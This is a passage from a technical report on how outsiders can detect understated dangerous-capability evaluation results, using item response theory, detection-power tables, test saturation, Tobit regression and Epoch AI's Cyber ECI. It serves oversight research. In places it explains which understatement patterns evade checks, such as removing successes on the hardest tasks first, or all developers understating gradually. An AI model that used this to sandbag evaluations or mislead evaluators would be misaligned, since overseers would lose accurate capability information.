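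The comparison needs a reference model because a paraphrase can change a question's difficulty. On one test, models that had not been trained on the questions scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, a gap as large as the one deliberate leakage produced. An outsider also needs access to the model and a second version of every question, which are rarely available for a private biology test.

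*DualEval* (2026) needs only the results. It fits models and items together and looks for successes that are unlikely given the model's ability. With a clean earlier fit to compare against, the AUC for finding contaminated results was above 0.995. But the researchers created the contamination artificially, by changing wrong answers to right ones in the data. Real leaks may be less consistent, because a model can see a question in training and still get it wrong.

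Accidental errors in answer keys can help detect models that were trained on a test's questions or tuned too closely to it. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to these tests, but its answers alone can't show which.

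Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for tasks whose actual difficulty is far from the prediction. One programming task, whose description lacked necessary information, was much harder than predicted, with a success rate of 9%. Another, which OpenAI had linked to contamination, was easier than predicted. Two examples aren't enough to estimate how often this method would be wrong, and because the predictions are weak, many ordinary tasks would also be far from their predicted difficulty.

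### Where task models break down

If every model solves a task, or every model fails it, its difficulty has no finite best estimate. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions, 8% of their total, because all the ordinary language models gave the same answer. The share of such tasks can be far larger on a dangerous-capability test. Only Claude Mythos Preview had any full successes in Lee and Brumley's original ExploitBench results, so fitting an IRT model to those results would give almost no information about how the 41 flaws differ.

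The calculations also assume that tasks are independent once we know the model's ability. Suppose the first two tasks in the five-task example need the same tool, and whenever the first fails because of that tool, the second fails too. The chance of failing both then rises from 0.1% to 2%, and the ratio between the two patterns falls from about 41,000 to about 2,100. Assuming independence can therefore make failures caused by a broken tool look much more suspicious than they are.

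Poor elicitation is a bigger problem because the pattern of results can look natural. If it lowers the model's ability by two units, its chances of solving the five tasks fall to about 87%, 72%, 35%, 5% and 1%, and the expected total drops from 3.1 to 2.0. The most likely result is that the model solves the two easiest tasks and fails the rest, just as a properly tested weaker model would.

Ge and colleagues' results suggest that this happens in practice. They modelled an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the language model and one for the software around it. This predicted missing results almost as well as giving every combination of model and software its own ability. Weaker software therefore seems to lower performance on all tasks in roughly the same way, which person-fit can't detect. Their approach could help an outsider correct for known software, but not for software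 that appears nowhere else in the data.

### Publishing results task by task

Nearly everything here depends on results for single tasks, which, as Ge and colleagues point out, are not public for many major agent tests. Developers have a good reason not to publish hazardous biology questions, but the check requires only the number of attempts, successes and refusals for each task, listed under a fixed code that every developer uses.

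Such records would also help show whether two testers had the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose abilities couldn't be distinguished with a 40-item test, yet half of those pairs disagreed on more than a thousand individual items. When they retested one model through a commercial service after two months, its scores changed on 34% of the questions in one test, compared with the roughly 2% expected from ordinary variation.

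A deceptive developer could still fake a plausible pattern by removing successes on the hardest tasks first. Task-level records are therefore more useful for detecting broken tools, mishandled refusals and clumsy faking than for detecting careful fraud.

Even two subtotals, one for the easier tasks and one for the harder ones, would be useful. On the test with difficulties from 130 to 170, a model at 160 should solve about 19 of the 20 easier tasks and 10 of the 20 harder ones. If its developer reported 15 and 14, the total would still be 29, but a fully tested model of that ability would fail five or more of the easier tasks in fewer than one in 2,000 tests.

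## When a test stops being usable for detecting anomalies

A test can stop being useful to an outsider well before models score 0% or 100% on it. *Detection power* is the chance that a rule flags a report that understates a model's capability by a given amount. It is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of honest reports that the same rule flags, because a rule that flags every report has perfect power. A test's *usable range* is the span of capability over which its detection power stays above a chosen level.

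It is reasonable to look for an understatement of five index points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the ECI launched, gaining five points roughly corresponded to doubling METR's time horizon. A model that scored as if it were five points weaker would therefore seem to manage tasks only half as long. Five points is also about four months of progress at the frontier, close to the estimated gap between the early and released checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

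### Detection power on the 40-task test

The figures in this table were calculated for this report, using the imaginary test with 40 equally hard tasks, a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. For each index value, the outsider sets the highest limit that flags at most 5% of honest reports. Detection power is the chance that a model that performs as if it were five points weaker will score at or below that limit.

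| Model's index value | Expected score, fully tested | Expected score, tested as 5 points weaker | Detection power, luck only | Detection power, with scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 140 | 12% | 5% | 43% | 26% |
| 150 | 50% | 27% | 91% | 68% |
| 160 | 88% | 73% | 79% | 50% |
| 165 | 95% | 88% | 53% | 25% |
| 170 | 98% | 95% | 29% | 17% |

The fourth column assumes that luck on the 40 tasks is the only source of error. The last column also allows for differences between models with the same index value, using Epoch's formula with a scatter of 8 percentage points in the middle of the range. The outsider then has to lower the limit from 14 solved tasks to 12 for a model at 150, and from 35 to 33 for a model at 165.

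(Limits have to be whole tasks, which makes the figures a bit lumpy. For the model at 165, a limit of 33 flags only 2.8% of honest reports. A limit of 34 would raise detection power from 25% to 35%, but it would flag 5.3% of honest reports.)

If we call the test usable where an outsider catches at least half of five-point understatements, then with scatter it is usable from roughly 145 to 160. The frontier crosses that range in about 13 months. The chance of catching a five-point understatement never reaches 80%, the power researchers often aim for when they plan a study.

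Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the outsider knows the model's index value and the test's curve exactly. The earlier example of a prediction interval included uncertainty about both, and its lower limit for a model at 155 was a score of 49%. If that model performed like one at 150, it would score 50% on average, so the outsider would catch slightly less than half of such cases. An outsider who knew the index value and curve exactly would catch 63% of them.

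Detection power also determines how reassuring an unflagged report is. Suppose one developer in ten understates its model's score by five points. If a report passes the check, the chance that it is understated falls from 10% to about 4% for a model at 150, but only to 8% for a model at 165, and it stays at 10% for a model at 130.

### The floor and the ceiling are not equally bad

A model at 130 solves 0.7 tasks on average, so even a report of zero is within the normal range, however large the understatement. Near the ceiling, the size of the understatement matters a lot, as the next table shows for the same test with scatter.

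| Model's index value | Power if tested as 5 points weaker | 10 points weaker | 15 points weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 68% | 99% | over 99% |
| 165 | 25% | 86% | over 99% |
| 180 | 6% | 18% | 48% |

If a developer understates a strong model's capability by enough on a test near its ceiling, the score falls back to the steep part of the curve, where it is obviously too low. This limits how much the developer can hide, although the limit gets looser as models improve. At the floor, the same understatement only moves the score further along the flat part of the curve, so the test sets no limit.

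If a developer replaces a test on which its models score 95% with one on which they score 2%, it loses a weak check for anomalies and doesn't yet gain another, though the new test will probably be much more useful a year later.

### Omitted successes and weaker models

The understatement described so far comes from testing a weaker model or testing the right model badly. A developer might use an early checkpoint, a small token budget or poor prompts, then report the results truthfully. It could also test the model properly but leave some successes out of the report, either to deceive or because it marked correct solutions as wrong.

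These two kinds of understatement behave differently as a test fills up. Suppose the developer leaves out five successes. For a model at 150, the outsider would flag the report 29% of the time. That rises to 48% at 165, and at 170 the report would always be flagged, because an honest one would almost never show five failures. (At 130 there is usually at most one success to leave out.)

As scores approach a test's ceiling, the test gets better at detecting missing successes, because honest scores vary so little that five missing successes stand out. But it gets worse at detecting weak testing, such as the use of a weaker checkpoint. A model with a general capability score of 165 instead of 170 solves only about one fewer task in 40.

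For the same reason, a normal score on a test where scores are already near the ceiling is decent evidence that the developer hasn't discarded many results, but poor evidence that it tested the strongest version of the model with enough effort. To check the latter, an outsider needs either a harder test or details of the checkpoint, the token limit and the number of attempts. If results are available for each task, person-fit statistics may also help detect selective omissions.

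### How long a test lasts

On a logistic curve, the score is 10% when $\alpha(C-D) = -\ln 9$ and 90% when it is $+\ln 9$. The distance between those points is

$$\frac{2\ln 9}{\alpha} \approx \frac{4.4}{\alpha}$$

With a slope of 0.2, this span is 22 index points, or about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. With a slope of 0.5, it is about 9 points, or seven to eight months. A developer that releases one major model a year could go from below the steeper test's span to above it in a single release.

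The span from 10% to 90% is only a rough guide to the usable range. It is too wide for the 40-task test with a slope of 0.2, where detection power with scatter stays above 50% for only 15 points. It can be too narrow for a steep test. If the slope is 0.5, a model at 160 has an expected score of 99%. If it performed as if it were at 155, it should score 92%, which means about three failures in 40 tasks instead of almost none. If scatter is the same as in the middle of the range, the outsider would still catch this about half the time. But this requires every task to be solvable. If two or three tasks are faulty, honest reports will also show two or three failures.

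The best model may also score below 10% when a test is first published. If the 40-task test is published when the best model is at 130, the best models will take another eight months to reach 10%. To make the test useful straight away, the designer has to include some easier tasks, which also make the curve shallower and keep the test usable for longer.

Planning requires an estimate of the pace of progress, and AISI's estimate for cyber security has changed quickly. If five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the 22-point span is 4.4 doublings. At AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling, the test would have lasted almost three years. At its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, it would last 21 months. The conversion from points to doublings is crude because it comes from METR's general tasks, but the difference shows that a test can easily stop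 being usable earlier than its designers planned.

A test can stop being usable for one developer's models while remaining usable for another's. If the leading laboratory's model is at 170, beyond the usable range of the 40-task test, a competitor's new model at 155 is still within that range. It therefore makes more sense to judge whether a test is usable for each model separately than for all models at once.

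### Rules for retiring a test

By convention, health researchers consider a floor or ceiling effect significant if more than 15% of people get the lowest or highest possible score. *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery* cites Terwee and colleagues' *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007) for this rule. Researchers still use it. For example, *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* applied it to older patients with spinal fractures, counting how many had the lowest total (18 points) or the highest (126).

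The rule is easy to apply to AI tests, and it would have identified the floor in Lee and Brumley's original ExploitBench results, where eight of nine models never ran their own code. But it has three weaknesses for checking reports. It counts only scores exactly at the limit, so it would never detect the ceiling of a test like ExploitGym, on which perhaps a third of the tasks are impossible. It also depends on which models are in the sample, so adding old, weak models can hide a ceiling. Finally, it can identify a ceiling too late. If luck were the only source of error, about 14% of models at 165 would get a perfect score on the 40-task test, so the test would narrowly pass, even though the outsider would miss almost half of five-point understatements.

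Another option is to retire a test when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart, which is the idea behind the saturation index. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide in advance how they will respond when this happens, such as by revising, expanding or retiring the test. They also suggest publishing the spread of the top scores along with the highest one.

That is a sensible rule for a leaderboard, which exists to rank models, but the outsider checking a report compares one model's score with the score predicted for it. If the five best models all have an index value near 150, their scores on the 40-task test will be hard to separate, but the outsider is also most likely to notice there if one of those scores is understated. If the five best models instead range from 140 to 170, their scores might be very different, but the outsider still couldn't check the next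 model from the leading developer, which might be at 175.

A minimum-information rule fits the task better. Epoch's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% is a simple version. For a single test, the outsider can calculate the required precision from the understatement $\delta$ that they want to detect:

$$\text{SE}(C) \le \frac{\delta}{1.645 + z}$$

Here $\text{SE}(C)$ is the standard error of capability, including the scatter between models, and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%. $z$ is 0 for a detection power of 50% and 0.84 for 80%. The standard error should be taken at the midpoint between the model's index value and the understated value.

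To detect an understatement of five index points, the standard error can be at most 3.0 points for 50% power and 2.0 for 80%. On the 40-task test with scatter, the standard error is never below 2.2, so power never reaches 80%. The standard error rises to 3.0 about 8 points from the midpoint, which gives nearly the same usable range as the exact calculation. The smallest understatement that the outsider could catch 80% of the time is 5.6 points. Even with infinitely many tasks it would be 4 points, because models with the same index value would still score differently.

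Health researchers have a similar standard for whether a questionnaire can detect change in a patient. According to the hip-surgery review's account of Terwee and colleagues' criteria, one way to meet it is to detect changes smaller than the smallest important one. This standard suits anomaly detection better than the 15% rule because it starts from the size of change that matters.

The drawback is that the outsider has to know the test's difficulty, slope and scatter. When all the earlier scores are near the floor, estimates of these are too poor to calculate detection power, but the test isn't usable yet anyway. When only a few top scores are available, the 15% rule and the separation of the best models can still serve as warnings.

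### Running old and new tests together

When scores reach a test's ceiling, the obvious fix is a harder test. AISI has been building increasingly hard cyber tests since 2023. Each new test has to be introduced early enough that its usable range overlaps with the old one's.

Suppose a designer adds a second 40-task test with the same slope and a difficulty of 170. For a model at 165, the chance of detecting a five-point understatement is 25% with the old test and 52% with the new one. Using both raises it to about two-thirds, nearly as good as the old test at its best. If the new test has a difficulty of 190 instead, a model at 170 will be too strong for the old test and too weak for the new one. The outsider then has only the old test's 17% chance of detecting the understatement. Gemini 3 Pro was in much the same position on Google's two sets of hacking challenges.

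At the frontier's recent pace, tests spaced 20 points apart would have to appear about every 17 months. Developers would also have to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, because the new test's difficulty stays uncertain until some of those models score well on it.

The calculation for two tests assumes that their errors are independent. But a model that is unusually weak at cyber work will do badly on both, so the real gain is smaller. A new version of a test is even less independent of the old one because the two may share questions. When a model has taken both the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the corrected score, which avoids counting much the same evidence twice.

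Akhtar and colleagues suggest regularly replacing some of a test's questions. This can keep the test usable for longer, but the replacements may be easier or harder than the originals. If the designer keeps some old questions in each new version, an outsider can use them to adjust for the difference in difficulty.

### Censored regression

Another way to deal with floors and ceilings is the *Tobit* model, which James Tobin developed for data in which values beyond some limit are recorded as the limit. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores* gives the example of two students who both score zero on a test although their abilities may differ. The Tobit model treats their scores as "zero or lower" instead of as exact measurements.

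It assumes that each test-taker has an underlying score $y^*$ with no upper or lower limit. With a ceiling $u$, the recorded score is $y^*$ if that is below $u$, and $u$ otherwise. Suppose the expected underlying score is $\mu_i = a + bC_i$ and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The likelihood of all the scores is

$$L = \prod_{y_i < u} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma}\right) \prod_{y_i = u} \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{u - \mu_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

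where $\phi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. A score below the ceiling contributes the chance of that particular value. A score at the ceiling contributes the chance of reaching it or going beyond.

Suppose models with index values of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170 score 50%, 70%, 90%, 100% and 100%. Up to the ceiling, the score rises by 4 percentage points per index point. Ordinary regression treats the last two scores as exact, so it estimates a rise of only 2.6 points. For another developer's weaker model, at 145, it predicts 43%. The true expected score is 30%, so an honest report would seem 13 points too low. A Tobit model would recover the correct line and predict 30%.

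The Tobit correction can improve the curve used to check weaker models, but it doesn't help with a model that is itself at the ceiling. For a new model at 175, the Tobit line gives an underlying score of 150%. If the same model performed as if it were five points weaker, the line would give 130%. The developer would report 100% in both cases, so the correction can't recover the difference.

A standard Tobit model also needs a ceiling that the outsider knows. *Censored Regression Models with Unobserved Stochastic Censoring Thresholds* extends the method to unknown limits that vary between observations, but this requires further conditions and makes estimation harder. AI tests often have faulty tasks, so the top scores may bunch at 94%, 95% and 97% without any being exactly at the limit. A standard Tobit model with a ceiling of 100% would treat those as ordinary scores.

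Tobit models have had mixed results in medicine. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* simulated patients' questionnaire scores before and after treatment. Ordinary Tobit models didn't correct the analysis of score changes. Multilevel versions, which account for repeated measurements of the same patient, appeared to correct it under specific assumptions. The study recommends choosing a questionnaire without floor or ceiling effects where possible, since "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

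Epoch AI's own fit models the scatter in scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes those scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. A score of 0% on 13 tasks is therefore treated the same as 0% on a thousand, although the second is much stronger evidence that a model can't do the tasks. When the number of tasks is known, an outsider could preserve that difference by fitting the number of successes directly.

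### Pooling cyber tests in one index

A domain index combines many tests, so at any time some of them are likely to be in range. Epoch AI's Cyber ECI is the main public example. Epoch first estimates a difficulty and a slope for every test in a separate joint fit of the general data and the 34 added cyber tests, using its older least-squares method. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone. Finally, it rescales the results using the same two anchor models as the general index.

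To estimate uncertainty, Epoch repeats the joint fit on 200 random resamples of the data. For each resample, it resamples every model's cyber scores ten times and re-estimates the model's capability, which gives 2,000 values per model. A model can have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, as the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview does, so an outsider has no general value to compare with the cyber one.

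Saturated tests distort this fit very little, because a score of 98% is compatible with a wide range of capabilities and the model's other scores largely determine its estimated capability. But the fit must assume the correct ceiling. If faulty tasks limit a strong model to 85% and the fit assumes it could reach 100%, the low score will pull the estimate down.

The Cyber ECI can reveal a jump by one model but not faster growth in cyber ability across the field, because of how the joint fit estimates slopes. Suppose all models had improved at hacking twice as fast as they did, relative to their general capability. Scores on cyber tests would rise more steeply with the general index, and the fit would give those tests slopes twice as large. A model that gained 10 general points would then still gain about 10 cyber points. Fixing the two anchor models at 130 and 150 also forces the same 20-point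 gain between them, however much their hacking ability changed.

A jump by a single model hardly changes the slopes, because they depend on many models. The model's extra success therefore appears as a higher cyber value, which is how Epoch could estimate how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

The same mechanism limits what an outsider can detect. If one developer starts to understate its cyber scores, its models will fall behind on the index. If all developers do so by similar, gradually growing amounts, the fitted slopes will become shallower and every report will look normal. If only one developer's models have taken a test and all of their scores are too low, the test can also appear harder than it is, which hides the understatement.

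### Developers' own scores in the index

Developers supply the scores for 14 of the 59 tests in the general ECI, and apart from Cybench these are mostly old language tests. Epoch runs 13 itself and takes the other 32 from outside leaderboards. Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that developers may publish only their best results, but says the other sources reduce this bias because they report scores regardless of the outcome.

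The Cyber ECI depends more on developers' own publications. Epoch AI used them for the June 2026 version's results on CVE-Bench, CyScenarioBench, SCONE-Bench, and OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles and cyber ranges. Testing conditions also differ. OpenAI runs 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 environments. It also changed its set-up for the capture-the-flag puzzles between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch treats the results before and after that change as two separate tests. Epoch uses only runs with 100 million tokens from AISI's ranges, except for GPT-4o, whose performance had stopped improving well below that limit.

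A developer has reasons to publish high general scores and low scores on dangerous capabilities, so the bias that matters most when checking its report is the opposite of the one in the FAQ. If the developer runs every cyber test on a weaker checkpoint, leaving the disputed test out of the index isn't enough to remove the bias, because the remaining cyber scores are also too low.

Suppose a model is really at 150 and its developer tests it as if it were at 145. If the developer supplied half of the evidence behind the model's cyber value, that value would fall to about 147.5. The outsider would then have to detect a shortfall of 2.5 points instead of five, and detection power on the 40-task test would drop from 68% to 21%. If the developer supplied all of the evidence, the shortfall would disappear and the outsider would flag the report no more often than an honest one.

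Using only independent testers' scores avoids this problem, but it leaves fewer tests and a wider margin of error. The outsider should also save the difficulty and slope the index assigns to each test before seeing the disputed score. Epoch refits the general index as new results arrive, which can change a model's index value even when its test scores stay the same. The Cyber ECI may lag behind those updates.
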